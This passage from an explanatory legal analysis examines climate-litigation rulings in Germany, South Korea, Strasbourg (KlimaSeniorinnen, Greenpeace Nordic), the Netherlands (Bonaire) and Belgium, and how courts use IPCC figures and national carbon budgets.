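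The 55 percent target in section 3 did not gain the same rank. Missing it would break the statute but not in itself the constitution, because it was only a step towards the Paris goal (paragraph 238). The government had adopted the target in 2010, when it was presumably trying only to stay below 2 °C. In 2019 parliament wrote the more ambitious Paris goal into section 1 but kept the old number in section 3, so the complainants could argue that the two did not match.

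Parliament may change the goal, but only through a transparent process that the public can recognise and debate. A new provision that conflicts with the existing goal does not automatically replace it (paragraph 213). Otherwise, parliament could defend any lenient limit by saying that it had lowered its ambition by passing it. The court will hold parliament to the existing goal until it openly adopts a different one.

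Parliament would also have to justify a weaker goal under Article 20a, unless new research showed that warming was less dangerous than scientists now fear. New findings could also require parliament to adopt a stricter goal (paragraph 212). The federal parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2026), lists both the transparency requirement and a bar on backsliding in a paper on parliament's leeway in climate law.

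Repealing section 1 would therefore not free parliament from Article 20a, but it would make the judges' task harder. They would no longer have a temperature limit that parliament itself had put into the Act, and they had said that turning Article 20a into numbers is in principle not the courts' job (paragraph 207). They could look to the Paris Agreement, which Germany has ratified, but they would then have to explain why its goal still bound a parliament that had deliberately abandoned it.

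The court's rulings on new complaints may show how firmly it will hold parliament to its choices. According to the Deutscher Bundestag, the environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe and several individuals have challenged a July 2024 amendment to the Act, arguing that it fails to safeguard freedom over time. Lawyers at Rechtsanwälte Günther (2026) were still filing arguments in a related complaint in July 2026. At the end of November, the environmental group BUND and other claimants from the 2021 case went back to the court over three laws, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimaschützer klagen in Karlsruhe gegen schwarz-rote Politik* (2026).

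### Is the budget political, and the harm speculative?

The 6.7-gigatonne budget depends on choices that cannot be settled scientifically. The advisory council chose a warming limit of 1.75 °C and an equal share per person, but it could have chosen a different limit or given weight to wealth or past emissions. Some complainants put the national budget at only 3.465 gigatonnes, which the emissions allowed under the Act would have exceeded well before 2030. The federal government thought the uncertainties were too large to draw any conclusions. The judges arguably let an expert body's view of fairness into constitutional law.

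The court admitted that Article 20a does not prescribe Germany's share, but said that parliament may not choose the share arbitrarily, or escape its obligation by arguing that the share cannot be calculated (paragraph 225). The court reasoned that countries will cut emissions only if they trust one another to do the same, so Germany must choose a contribution that supports this trust. As for democracy, the court said that Article 20a exists partly to correct one of its weaknesses, because politicians think in election cycles and future generations have no vote (paragraph 206).

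The court's conclusion also depends less on the council's budget than it appears to. Germany's emissions in 2020 were a little over 40 percent below their 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic. Reaching 55 percent by 2030 would take cuts of about 1.5 percentage points a year, and reaching neutrality by 2050 would then take 2.25. Parliament's own goals thus left the faster cuts until after 2030, whatever the national budget. This supports the demand for an early plan, though it doesn't show that the later cuts would be unbearable.

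The other objection is that nobody knows what will happen after 2030. New technology might make deep cuts painless, or later parliaments might let Germany miss the goal. The court answered that emissions are effectively irreversible, so a person who waited for the restrictions might find it too late to sue (paragraph 130). It treated technology as a reason for planning, since businesses need time and incentives to develop it.

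The possibility that later parliaments will do too little is harder to answer. The complainants would then suffer more warming instead of harsh restrictions, and they had lost their claim about warming. The freedom argument depends on the assumption that the state will eventually do what Article 20a requires. That is doubtful as a prediction, but a constitutional court can hardly assume that future parliaments will ignore the constitution.

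### South Korea's missing nineteen years

The closest parallel is an August 2024 ruling by the Constitutional Court of Korea (2024). South Korea's 2021 climate statute required the country to cut emissions to at least 35 percent below 2018 levels by 2030 and aimed for carbon neutrality by 2050. A presidential decree raised the 2030 target to 40 percent. The statute set no numerical targets for 2031 to 2049, although the government had to review its targets every five years. The complainants in the four joined cases included teenagers, young children and one who had not yet been born when the case was filed.

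South Korea's court, like Germany's, left the 2030 target in place. The complainants calculated that an equal share per person would use up the country's budget for 1.5 °C by about 2025. With a share based on current emissions, the budget would last until about 2032. The court found that no method of dividing the budget among countries was agreed on widely enough for judges to apply. It also noted that a straight line from 2018 to neutrality in 2050 would require a cut of 37.5 percent by 2030, slightly less than the government's target of 40 percent.

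The court did object to the missing targets, because it thought that a government reviewing its targets every five years would be tempted to spare industry in the short term and leave the hard cuts for later. It had evidence for this, since South Korea had been setting targets since 2009, yet its emissions rose until 2018, and in 2016 the government replaced its 2020 target with a 2030 target that was no stricter. As in *Urgenda*, an abandoned target gave the court a reason not to simply trust the government's assurances.

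Unlike the German court, the South Korean court did not need a separate freedom claim, because South Korea's constitution gives citizens an enforceable right to a healthy environment. The court considered the burden on future freedom when deciding whether the state had provided the minimum protection this right requires, and held that it had not. The complainants therefore won on the kind of claim that had failed in Germany, where the court had accepted a promise of later targets as adequate protection of life and health. The Korean court required at least rough figures in the statute.

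The Korean judges also held that parliament must set the long-term path, because it affects so many people's rights and requires broad agreement. They quoted a 12-year-old complainant who pointed out that adults can vote and children cannot. The court gave parliament until 28 February 2026 but let it decide the size of the targets. According to International IDEA's *Do-Hyun Kim et al v South Korea (Constitutional Court, 2024)*, parliament missed the deadline, and the amended statute followed in September.

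### Why the German states escaped

After the 2021 order, a group of mostly minors and young adults tried the same argument against the German states, only some of which had their own climate laws. In January 2022 the court admitted none of the eleven complaints. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding the regulation of greenhouse gas reduction pathways* (2022), a law can have an advance effect on freedom only if the legislature is bound by an emissions budget that is at least roughly recognisable. Neither the Basic Law nor federal law gave any individual state such a budget, so high emissions now would not legally compel a state to restrict people later.

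No law required Bavaria to stay within a set share of Germany's emissions budget, although one could have calculated a share from its population, as the advisory council had done for Germany. If Bavaria exceeded that share, other states could emit less to compensate. In *Urgenda*, the Dutch Supreme Court had relied on evidence about the country's wealth and emissions where the law similarly set no share, but the German court did not do the same for the states.

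The court also held that complainants must generally challenge a legislature's rules on permitted emissions as a whole, because a single act or omission will rarely shift a disproportionate burden onto the future. This makes the doctrine hard to use against individual policies. A complaint seeking a speed limit on German motorways also failed in 2022.

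## KlimaSeniorinnen: what the European Court of Human Rights requires of a climate framework

In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights found much the same fault in Swiss climate law that German judges had found in Germany's. Swiss statutes set no targets for some of the years before 2050, and the government had never calculated how much the country could still emit. The ruling reaches further than the German one because any of the 46 states that are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights could face a similar complaint.

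KlimaSeniorinnen is an association of more than 2,000 women in Switzerland whose average age is 73. The association and four individual women argued that heatwaves are especially dangerous to older women and that the state was doing too little to limit warming. In the *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated Article 8, on private and family life. It unanimously found a breach of Article 6, on access to a court, because the Swiss courts had dismissed the association's case without seriously considering it. The court did not decide whether the right to life in Article 2 also applied.

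### From Paris pledges to a right under Article 8

The court's earlier environmental cases concerned local dangers, but greenhouse gases come from countless sources, and a state can cut them deeply only by changing its whole economy. The judges therefore adapted that case law (paragraphs 415 to 422).

The court had to adapt its approach to causation because no claimant can prove that a particular heatwave would have been milder if Switzerland had cut its emissions faster. It held that a state is responsible if reasonable measures it failed to take "could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome" or reducing the harm (paragraph 444). Like the Dutch Supreme Court, it rejected the argument that one country's emissions are too small to matter.

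The court cannot enforce the Paris Agreement (paragraph 454), but it can read the Convention in the light of commitments that states have voluntarily accepted, including those under the Paris Agreement (paragraph 456). Neither Switzerland nor the eight other governments that intervened disputed the IPCC's findings. On this basis the court held that Article 8 gives people a right to effective protection by the state from the serious effects of climate change on their lives, health, well-being and quality of life (paragraph 519). The state therefore has a positive obligation to adopt rules capable of mitigating climate change and to apply them in practice (paragraph 545).

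### Less choice about the aim than about the means

The court usually leaves states a wide margin of appreciation in environmental cases. In paragraph 543 of KlimaSeniorinnen, it kept that margin wide for the choice of means, such as whether to tax heating oil or ban new oil boilers, but reduced it for the aim, which covers both the commitment to fight climate change and the targets this requires.

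The court gave several reasons for the reduced margin, including the risk of irreversible harm and states' poor record over several decades. It also relied on the states' own acceptance of the goal of carbon neutrality. After accepting that goal, a government could hardly claim that having targets consistent with it was a matter of national preference. The states' own pledges therefore helped narrow their discretion, although no single pledge became binding.

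Some choices are hard to classify as targets or means. Switzerland, for instance, wanted to meet part of its 2030 target by paying for emission cuts abroad. That could be a means of meeting the target or a way of setting a lower target at home, and the court described the plan without saying which margin of appreciation applied.

### What paragraph 550 asks for

The court held that each state must make substantial and progressive cuts, with a view to reaching net neutrality within about three decades, and must put its interim targets into binding national rules (paragraphs 548 and 549). Paragraph 550 then lists five things to which national authorities must have "due regard":

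- **(a) A timeline and a total.** The state needs a date for carbon neutrality and a carbon budget for the years until then, or an equivalent way of quantifying future emissions. A date alone is not enough, because two countries that both reach neutrality in 2050 can emit very different amounts on the way.
- **(b) Interim targets.** The state must set targets and pathways, by sector or by some other method, that are capable in principle of meeting its overall goal. It cannot leave a stretch of years empty or postpone so much that the later cuts become unrealistic.
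- **(c) Evidence of progress.** The state has to show that it has met its targets or is on the way to meeting them, which in practice means regular emissions figures that outsiders can compare with the targets.
- **(d) Updating.** The state must revise its targets with due diligence and on the best available evidence, so it cannot keep a target from 2010 if newer science has made it inadequate.
- **(e) Timely and consistent action.** This applies both to making the law and to carrying it out. A good statute that arrives ten years late can still leave the state in breach.

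The court assesses a state's climate framework as a whole, so a state that falls short on one point has not necessarily violated the Convention (paragraph 551). States must also adapt to the warming they cannot prevent, give the public the relevant information and have a procedure for taking people's views into account (paragraphs 552 to 554).

### Switzerland's missing years

The court assessed Swiss law as it stood on 14 February 2024. The cuts in the table are all measured against 1990 levels:

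| Years | What Swiss statutes required |
|---|---|
| 2013–2020 | 20 percent by 2020 |
| 2021–2024 | A further 1.5 percentage points a year |
| 2025–2030 | No target |
| 2031–2040 | At least 64 percent on average, and 75 percent by 2040 |
| 2041–2050 | At least 89 percent on average, and net zero by 2050 |

The last two rows come from a new Climate Act, which voters approved in June 2023 but which had not yet come into force.

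The gap from 2025 to 2030 arose from a referendum. In 2017 the government proposed cutting emissions by 50 percent by 2030, with 30 percentage points of that at home and the rest abroad. Voters rejected the resulting statute in June 2021, and parliament then extended the old one, but only until the end of 2024. The government argued that voters had objected to the proposed measures, not the goal. The court replied that there was still a gap in the law, whatever its cause and however a country organises its lawmaking (paragraph 561). The Climate Act left the government to propose concrete measures "in good time", which the court did not accept as a substitute for having them.

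Switzerland had a target for those years under the Paris Agreement, a December 2021 pledge to cut emissions by at least 50 percent by 2030. The court acknowledged this pledge but treated the period as unregulated, because the targets had to be part of binding domestic law. A government therefore cannot meet its obligations under Article 8 simply by filing a pledge with the UN.

The court also considered Switzerland's record. In 2009 the Swiss government reported that industrialised countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40 percent by 2020, the same IPCC range as in *Urgenda*, and that a 20 percent cut would not be enough in the long term. Parliament still set a target of 20 percent, which the government admitted Switzerland had missed. The court cited an average cut of about 11 percent from 2013 to 2020, though comparing an eight-year average with a target for the final year probably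 exaggerates the shortfall.

The last problem was that Switzerland had no carbon budget. The government said that no established method existed for calculating a national budget and that its policy was roughly equivalent to having one. The court was not convinced that a state could regulate its emissions effectively without quantifying their limits in some way (paragraph 570). It agreed with the German court in *Neubauer* that uncertainty about a country's fair share does not excuse the country from working out that share. The association had submitted its own estimate, under which Switzerland was planning to emit more than an equal share per person. The court recorded the estimate but based its finding on the lack of any official figure.

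### Why the court named no percentage

Like Urgenda, the association asked for a specific emissions target, though it left the choice of measures to Switzerland. It wanted the court to say that Switzerland had to cut emissions by at least 40 percent by 2030 and reach neutrality by 2050, but the court declined.

One reason was that the Paris temperature goal is global and cannot by itself show whether one country is doing enough, since each state has to define its own path according to its emissions and circumstances (paragraph 547). The court also did not need a number to decide the case. The two sides disagreed about several studies of Swiss policy, but the judges left that dispute unresolved because the gaps in the statutes were plain without the studies (paragraph 557).

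The court's judgments mainly declare whether a state has violated the Convention, and the state then chooses how to remedy any violation. Because climate policy is complex, the judges thought Switzerland was better placed than they were to choose the measures (paragraph 657). They awarded the association €80,000 for its costs and left supervision to the Committee of Ministers, a body of government representatives. According to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland*, the committee was still dissatisfied with Switzerland's progress and asked for another report in 2026.

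### Associations can sue, but individuals rarely can

The Convention does not allow an *actio popularis*, a complaint in the general interest by someone the problem does not personally affect. This rule normally excludes people with no real connection to a case, but climate change affects everyone to some degree. The court feared that a generous test for who may complain would let almost anybody challenge national policy, and that a strict one would prevent judges from reviewing even obvious failures by the state (paragraphs 483 to 485). It chose a very strict test for individuals and a more generous one for associations.

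An individual must be highly exposed to the effects of climate change and have a pressing need for personal protection because measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate (paragraph 487). None of the four women met this test. Three had filed medical records and described their difficulties during heatwaves, but the court saw no critical condition that personal precautions or the adaptation measures available in Switzerland could not relieve. The fourth had asthma but had never seen a doctor about heatwaves. The second half of the test will be especially hard to meet in rich countries, where people can more easily protect themselves.

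To bring a climate case under paragraph 502, an association must be lawfully established in the country or entitled to act there. Its purpose must include defending the human rights of its members or other affected people, and it must be genuinely qualified to represent them. It does not have to show that any of them would qualify as a victim. KlimaSeniorinnen could therefore win its case even though its co-applicants lacked standing. The court reasoned that climate cases are expensive and complex, and that associations may be one of the few ways for people with little political influence, including the young, to be heard. Most European countries already let environmental associations bring some cases in their own courts.

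### Judge Eicke's dissent

Tim Eicke, the judge elected for the United Kingdom, cast the only vote against the finding on Article 8. He accepted that climate change is urgent and agreed that Switzerland had breached Article 6. "At a push", he would also have accepted a procedural violation of Article 8 over access to courts and information. But he thought the majority had gone beyond interpreting the Convention and created a new right.

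The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had been asking governments since 1999 to add environmental protection to the Convention, but they had not. Eicke argued that judges may not use interpretation to add a right that states have deliberately left out. The majority replied that the Convention still protects only people affected by environmental harm, not the environment itself, and that judges must read it in the light of present-day conditions. It could also point to older cases in which the court had required states to regulate dangerous activities with rules suited to the particular risk (paragraph 538). The danger from greenhouse gases depends on total global emissions, so a limit on total emissions is arguably such a rule. This makes the carbon budget less of a departure from earlier cases than Eicke suggested, although nothing in the text of Article 8 mentions or implies one.

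Eicke's criticism of the standing rule is harder to answer. Under Article 34 of the Convention, an organisation may complain if it claims to be a victim itself. Eicke was willing to consider an exception if no individual could ever qualify. But the majority had rejected the four women's complaints because their evidence was too weak, which implied that someone with better evidence could qualify, so he saw no need for an exception for associations. In his view, the court had allowed the *actio popularis* it claimed to exclude.

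The majority distinguished between being a victim and representing victims, and relied on an earlier case in which the court had let an organisation complain on behalf of a man who had died. The Swiss women, unlike that man, were able to speak for themselves and did so. The better defence of the rule is practical, because by the time an individual was ill enough to qualify, the emissions that contributed to the illness would already be in the atmosphere.

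Eicke also doubted that judges could do the work. A UN team that reviewed Swiss climate data in 2022 had 21 experts, and Switzerland's latest national report ran to 297 pages. The judges needed little of that expertise in this case, because they could see from the statutes that targets were missing. They would need much more in a case against a state with a complete set of targets and a published budget, where the only dispute was whether the numbers were good enough.

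Eicke was also uneasy that the court based its finding of a violation partly on Swiss voters' rejection of a law. The majority answered, much as the German court had, that short-term interests may prevail in political decisions about the climate, which adds to the case for judicial review (paragraph 420). Finally, Eicke worried that the ruling would give people false hope and distract governments from cutting emissions.

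### How procedural are these duties?

In paragraph 283 of its 2025 judgment on Norway's oil licences, the court rightly described the obligations in *KlimaSeniorinnen* as substantive, although much of paragraph 550 looks procedural. A state must set targets, quantify its emissions, report on its progress and update its plans, and it keeps wide freedom over how to cut emissions. But it must also reach neutrality within about three decades, so a state that planned to reach it in 2090 would miss the deadline even if it followed a proper procedure.

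The budget can restrict a state more than the deadline does. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and plans to cut this to zero in a straight line over thirty years. It will emit 1,500 million tonnes in total. If its share of the global budget for 1.5 °C is only 1,000 million tonnes, it must reach zero in twenty years or make much steeper cuts at the start. The budget therefore determines how fast the country must cut emissions, though the government still chooses the measures.

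The limit depends on how the country calculates its share, and the court did not prescribe a method. It said states must act on the basis of equity and their own capabilities (paragraph 571), which rules out a purely self-serving calculation but leaves several defensible ones. Paragraph 550 also requires the budget to match "national and/or global" commitments, so a government could argue that its budget need only match its own, weaker national goal. That argument would fit poorly with the court's reliance on the Paris Agreement, but the wording allows it.

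A government that publishes a generous carbon budget may therefore satisfy point (a) without changing its policy much. But if its interim targets add up to more emissions than the budget allows, claimants can use the official figure to show the contradiction, without asking judges to decide what a fair share is. The duty to quantify is procedural when first imposed, but the resulting figure can later support a substantive claim.

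### Norway's oil licences

The court applied its new approach to a narrower question on 28 October 2025. In 2016 Norway granted ten licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. Greenpeace Nordic, the youth organisation Young Friends of the Earth and six young people complained that the state had not first assessed the effects on the climate, including emissions from burning the fuel abroad. The seven judges unanimously found no violation of Article 8. *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg* (Heri and Jamali, 2025) notes that the judges also rejected claims about discrimination, climate anxiety and Indigenous rights.

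As in the Swiss case, the standing rule excluded the individual applicants but let both organisations proceed. Three of the individuals were Indigenous Sámi, and several described climate anxiety but had no medical certificates. Greenpeace Nordic qualified even though it has supporters and donors instead of members.

In *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in Norway's favour but added a procedural duty to the law. Before a state authorises an activity that could seriously worsen climate change, it must carry out a timely and comprehensive assessment, in good faith and using the best available science (paragraph 318). For oil and gas production, the state must at least estimate the expected emissions (including those from burning the fuel at home and abroad), consider whether the project is compatible with its climate obligations, and consult the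 public while all options are still open (paragraph 319).

Norway had not done all this before granting the licences, and the court agreed that the process had not been fully comprehensive. But a company that finds oil in Norway needs further approval before extracting it, and the court held that a full assessment at that stage would be soon enough. It gave three reasons for expecting one. Norway's Supreme Court had said that the authorities must refuse approval if climate considerations require it. The EFTA Court, which interprets European economic law for Norway, had held that national courts must remedy missing assessments. And the government had given an official assurance that it would assess emissions from burning the fuel before approving new projects.

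The third reason was Norway's own pledge, which this time helped the government. The pledge was open to doubt because Norway had apparently approved several projects without such an assessment. The Norwegian Grandparents' Climate Campaign, which intervened in the case, said that this practice had continued despite the pledge. The court accepted that frequent exemptions would defeat the purpose of the duty (paragraph 332) but found no structural problem, which was a lenient reading of the record. If Norway breaks its pledge, however, the next claimants will be able to show that the court relied on it.

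### Bonaire

On 28 January 2026 the Hague District Court, which had decided *Urgenda* in 2015, ruled in a case that Greenpeace Netherlands and eight Bonaire islanders had brought against the Dutch state. An interim decision in September 2024 had allowed Greenpeace to pursue the collective action, according to The Peoples Tribune's *Historic ruling*. Verfassungsblog's *The Bonaire Climate Case* (2026) describes the ruling as an important first chance, after *KlimaSeniorinnen* and the International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion, for a national court to specify what states must do to cut emissions.

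The court found two violations of the Convention. Dutch climate policy did not adequately protect the islanders' private and family life under Article 8. One reason, according to Jones Day's *Hague District Court Rules the State of the Netherlands Must Adopt Absolute* (2026), was that the policy lacked absolute targets for cutting emissions. The state had also discriminated against the islanders, contrary to Article 14. The Peoples Tribune reports the court's reasoning that the state could have a different policy for Bonaire than for the European Netherlands, but had no good reason to act later and less systematically on an island where the effects of climate change are earlier and more severe.

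The orders follow the Strasbourg checklist closely. According to the Hague District Court's *Dutch State insufficiently protects Bonaire inhabitants against climate change*, the state has eighteen months to write binding interim targets for the whole economy into national law. It must also draw up and carry out an adaptation plan for Bonaire by 2030. Wijn & Stael's *ESG litigation under the WAMCA* adds that the interim targets must cover the period up to 2050 and that the state must disclose how much the country may still emit, which corresponds to the carbon budget in point (a).

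Clifford Chance's *Dutch lower court finds Netherlands climate policy breaches the human rights* (2026) reports that the Dutch court in the Bonaire case, unlike the court in *Urgenda*, prescribed no figures. Its order is looser in that respect but covers a quarter of a century instead of a single year. The order also goes further than *KlimaSeniorinnen*, because it gives the legislature a deadline and specifies what the new law must contain. The government has appealed, and The Daily Herald's *Dutch continue appeal in Bonaire climate case* reports that it decided to continue despite growing pressure to stop.

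## Why courts need an agreed scientific measure

The Hague District Court set a percentage for emissions cuts in 2015 but prescribed no figures in 2026. Although climate science had become more certain in the meantime, judges no longer had an up-to-date figure, accepted by governments, for how much a country like the Netherlands should cut.

### What governments approve, and what they only accept

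An IPCC assessment consists of long chapters by hundreds of scientists and a short Summary for Policymakers. Government delegates approve the summary line by line in a session with the scientists. They accept the chapters without discussing them line by line, and acceptance means that a chapter gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of its subject (IPCC, 2024).

Approval is slow. In February 2022 governments and scientists spent two weeks on a 35-page summary, with long arguments over "losses and damages", according to Bomzan (2022), in *IPCC*. Fielder Cook (2022), a Quaker observer at the next session, reports in *IPCC 56th Session Mitigation of Climate Change FWCC interventions* that delegates negotiated the wording of the summary but could not change the chapters, and that the IPCC could refuse changes that would compromise the science. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*,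 argues that this process makes governments active participants and gives them a sense of ownership of the text.

A government's approval of an IPCC report works almost like an admission in court. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights gave IPCC reports particular importance, partly because of how the IPCC reviews, approves and corrects them (paragraph 429). Switzerland instead challenged the Climate Action Tracker, an independent project that rates national climate policies, and two other studies, none of which governments had approved. It said all three rested on subjective assumptions (paragraph 359).

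### Where 25 to 40 percent came from

The Dutch courts in *Urgenda* used a range from a table in chapter 13 of the IPCC's 2007 report on cutting emissions. Governments had accepted that chapter without approving it line by line, but they later endorsed the range itself at the annual climate conferences.

The table combined two kinds of research. The first, climate scenarios, supplied the global total for emissions. To limit warming to between 2 and 2.4 °C, greenhouse gases would have to level off at the equivalent of 445 to 490 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and global emissions would have to fall by 50 to 85 percent by 2050. Only six of the 177 scenarios the IPCC assessed were this strict.

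Other studies divided the remaining emissions between developed and developing countries in several ways. Under "contraction and convergence", for example, emissions per person in every country move towards the same level by an agreed date. Under "multistage" schemes, countries take on stricter duties as they grow richer. The IPCC merged the results into one range, leaving out extreme cases in which one group of countries made all the cuts. It also assumed that developing countries would limit their emissions substantially. Michel den Elzen and Niklas Höhne, who compiled the table, later estimated that those countries would have to keep their 2020 emissions about 15 to 30 percent below what they would otherwise have been.

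The range therefore already contained a set of answers to who should do how much. Judges could use it without seeming to choose an answer themselves, because the IPCC had collected the answers and governments had repeated the resulting range for years.

It applied only to 2020, however, and the IPCC has not produced an equally usable replacement. The claimants in *KlimaSeniorinnen* read the IPCC's 2014 report as requiring countries like Switzerland to cut emissions by at least 40 percent, and possibly as much as 100 percent, by 2030 (paragraph 76). A range that wide gives a judge little to use except its lower end. The IPCC's more recent headline figures for 2030 are for the whole world.

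### Danger, threshold and share

A court may want science to establish whether a danger exists, when it becomes unacceptable, and how much one state must do about it. Scientists can settle the first question almost alone. The European Court took it "as a matter of fact" that there were reliable signs of a serious threat from human-caused climate change, and that states knew of it and could act (paragraph 436).

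Setting the threshold also takes a value judgement, as the German court pointed out in *Neubauer*. In the Swiss case, the campaign groups Our Children's Trust and Oxfam argued that the 1.5 °C and 2 °C limits came from political compromise. They wanted the court to use a limit of 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, which the world had passed long before (the level in 2021 was about 416). The court instead used the temperature goals that states had accepted in the Paris Agreement, so it did not have to defend them as its own choice, even though they may be too lenient.

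Dividing the work among states is harder still, because governments have agreed on general principles but no formula. The main methods are these:

- **Equality:** Everyone in the world gets the same amount, so a country's share depends on its population.
- **Responsibility:** Countries that emitted more in the past get less now.
- **Capability:** Richer countries get less because they can afford to cut faster.
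- **Grandfathering:** Each country keeps its present share of world emissions, which rewards those that pollute most.

Scientists can calculate what each method implies, but choosing between them is an ethical decision.

### Switzerland's share, calculated two ways

*KlimaSeniorinnen* records enough figures to do the calculation for Switzerland (paragraphs 69, 77 and 569). The simplest version gives everyone an equal share from 2020:

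1. For a 67 percent chance of staying under 1.5 °C, the world could emit another 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020.
2. Switzerland has about 0.11 percent of the world's population, so its equal share was 440 million tonnes.
3. It emitted 43.4 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2020. At that rate, its share would last about ten years, until early 2030.
4. That is too pessimistic, because the 43.4 million tonnes include other gases while the budget covers only carbon dioxide, and Switzerland planned to cut its emissions. Allowing for this, the association calculated that the share would run out around 2034.

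Switzerland's target date for net zero was 2050. For an 83 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, its share of the remaining global carbon budget would be only 330 million tonnes of CO2, which would run out around 2030. For a 50 percent chance, its share would be about 550 million tonnes. Choosing the odds is also an ethical decision, since it determines how much risk other people must bear.

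Other sharing rules give very different answers. KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz's *Communication in accordance with Rule 9*, a January 2025 filing to the body that supervises the judgment, includes estimates by three scientists, Setu Pelz, Yann Robiou du Pont and Zebedee Nicholls. They used methods from the EU's scientific advisory board on climate change, with its most generous settings. Their figures start in 2023 and assume an even chance of staying under 1.5 °C, so they are not directly comparable with the 440 million tonnes above, but they can be compared with one another:

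| Sharing rule | Million tonnes left at the start of 2023 | When the share runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Equal per person, counted from 2015 | 260 | Before the end of 2032, if Switzerland meets its targets |
| Equal per person, counted from 1990 | 90 | Before the end of 2025, at 2022 emission levels |
| Adjusted for wealth, counted from 2015 | None | By 2020 |
| Adjusted for wealth, counted from 1990 | None | By 1999 |

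The starting year matters because a later start leaves more past emissions uncounted. KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz compares this to five friends sharing a pizza cut into five equal slices. One eats a slice and then insists on dividing the other four equally among all five friends. That friend ends up with 36 percent of the pizza, and the others get 16 percent each.

These figures all exclude emissions from making the goods that Switzerland imports. The claimants put the country's footprint at 13 tonnes per person when those emissions are included, compared with about 5 tonnes emitted at home.

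Switzerland again replied that no agreed method exists. It also added up the emissions its existing targets would allow between 2020 and 2050, about 660 million tonnes, and described the total as equivalent to a budget. But a total derived from the targets cannot show whether they are strict enough.

The two sides' filings also differ over what share of the global budget that total represents. Switzerland first put it at 0.13 percent, only slightly more than its share of world population. Greenpeace International and Climate Litigation Network's *Communication in accordance with Rule 9.2* (2025) gives 0.33 percent, three times its population share, and attributes the figure to Switzerland's own submissions. The 660 million tonnes are 0.13 percent of a global budget of 500 billion tonnes and 0.33 percent of a budget of 200 billion. The lower budget is hard to justify for emissions counted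 from 2020, when the IPCC's even-chance figure was 500 billion. Both percentages also compare a total for all greenhouse gases with a budget for carbon dioxide alone.

A judge might avoid choosing a rule by asking whether a state's plans fail under every reasonable one. At a 67 percent chance, Switzerland's do. Even grandfathering would give it only about 400 million tonnes, because by its own account it produces about 0.1 percent of world emissions. At a 50 percent chance, the result is less clear. The equal share from 2020 rises to 550 million tonnes, and the carbon dioxide in the planned 660 million tonnes might come close to that. This approach therefore works best against a state whose plans far exceed its share.

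### Belgium: finding a number after the range expired

On 30 November 2023 the Brussels Court of Appeal showed that a court could still order emissions cuts of a specific percentage. In *Klimaatzaak* ("climate case"), an association of that name and thousands of citizens had sued the Belgian federal state and the country's three regions. A lower court found in 2021 that the authorities had broken the law but refused to set a target, because it thought that would breach the separation of powers. The appeal court ordered the federal state, Flanders and the Brussels region to do their part in cutting emissions from Belgian territory by at least 55 percent from 1990 levels by 2030. It found no breach by Wallonia, the third region.

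The appeal court could not take a figure for 2030 from the old IPCC range, so it relied on newer climate science and on the EU's target of at least 55 percent, which Belgium and every other member government had endorsed in December 2020. The claimants had asked for more than 55 percent, and the court treated that figure as a minimum.

This is a reasonable way to find a minimum, but it is weaker than the Dutch method. The 25 to 40 percent range came from researchers who had compared ways of dividing emissions cuts among countries, and governments adopted it afterwards. The 55 percent figure was a political target for the EU as a whole, shaped by both scientific advice and negotiation over what member states would accept. EU law also divides the cuts unequally among member states. For sectors outside the EU's main emissions trading system, such as road transport and buildings, it requires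 Belgium to cut emissions by 47 percent from 2005 levels. A court that applies the EU average to Belgium therefore has to explain why it may set that division aside, much as the Dutch courts had to.

The Belgian method also depends heavily on governments' own pledges. If the EU had chosen 45 percent, the judges would have had much less support for ordering 55 percent. The order did not specify how much of the cut each of the three authorities had to make.

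*Klimaatzaak* came less than five months before the European Court declined to name a percentage in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. Together, the rulings suggest that a national court can still find a percentage if its government has recently endorsed one, but that IPCC reports alone will rarely provide one.

### Can a country live within its fair share?

Soon after the *KlimaSeniorinnen* judgment, the legal scholar Chris Hilson called carbon budgets its most ambiguous part. Jevgeniy Bluwstein goes further in *The Trouble with Carbon Budgets, Offsets and Removals in Climate Litigation* (2026), arguing that the court created an "implementation paradox". It endorsed a national budget and held states responsible for emissions from imported goods, but avoided the contentious issues of offsets, where a state pays for cuts elsewhere and counts them as its own, and the removal of carbon dioxide from the air.

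On a fair-share calculation, Switzerland's carbon budget is already below zero. Staying within it would require what Bluwstein calls an "emergency brake", which no state could withstand. An equal share per person leaves a small budget, but staying within it would require cutting emissions at a rate no country has sustained. According to the scientists' figures, Switzerland would have to cut emissions every year by 6.4 percent of their 2022 level and reach net zero by 2038 to stay within 260 million tonnes. World emissions fell by about 5 percent in 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy, and rose again the next year.

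The scientists' report had already proposed that a country that has used up its share should cut emissions at home as fast as it can and make up the rest by removing carbon dioxide permanently or paying for cuts abroad. Bluwstein thinks states already rely too much on questionable offsets and speculative removals. The Center for International Environmental Law, one of the Swiss claimants' supporters, likewise told the European Court that states should not give up proven cuts in favor of such methods (paragraph 405).

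Another answer is that a state should have to calculate its fair share of the carbon budget even if it cannot stay within that share. Verfassungsblog's *Quantifying Fair Share Carbon Budgets* (2025) accepts that people will disagree about what is fair, and that under many principles the EU has already used up its share. But it argues that states should have little discretion over whether to quantify their shares, because the public could then see how far a government's plans exceed its share and who bears the burden.

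This answer is partly convincing, because Bluwstein's paradox is most serious if a court enforces a fair-share budget as a strict limit, which no court has yet done. But a budget that a state may exceed as long as it says so is a weak protection. Völkerrechtsblog also criticises the Hague District Court for treating the words "through a carbon budget or otherwise" in *KlimaSeniorinnen* as leaving the method open, and for not specifying how far substitutes may replace feasible domestic cuts.

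### What a usable measure needs

A court can use a scientific measure to judge a government's whole policy if the measure has four properties:

- **It is quantified.** Judges can compare a 20 percent target with a 25 percent minimum. They cannot do much with a finding that emissions must fall "rapidly".
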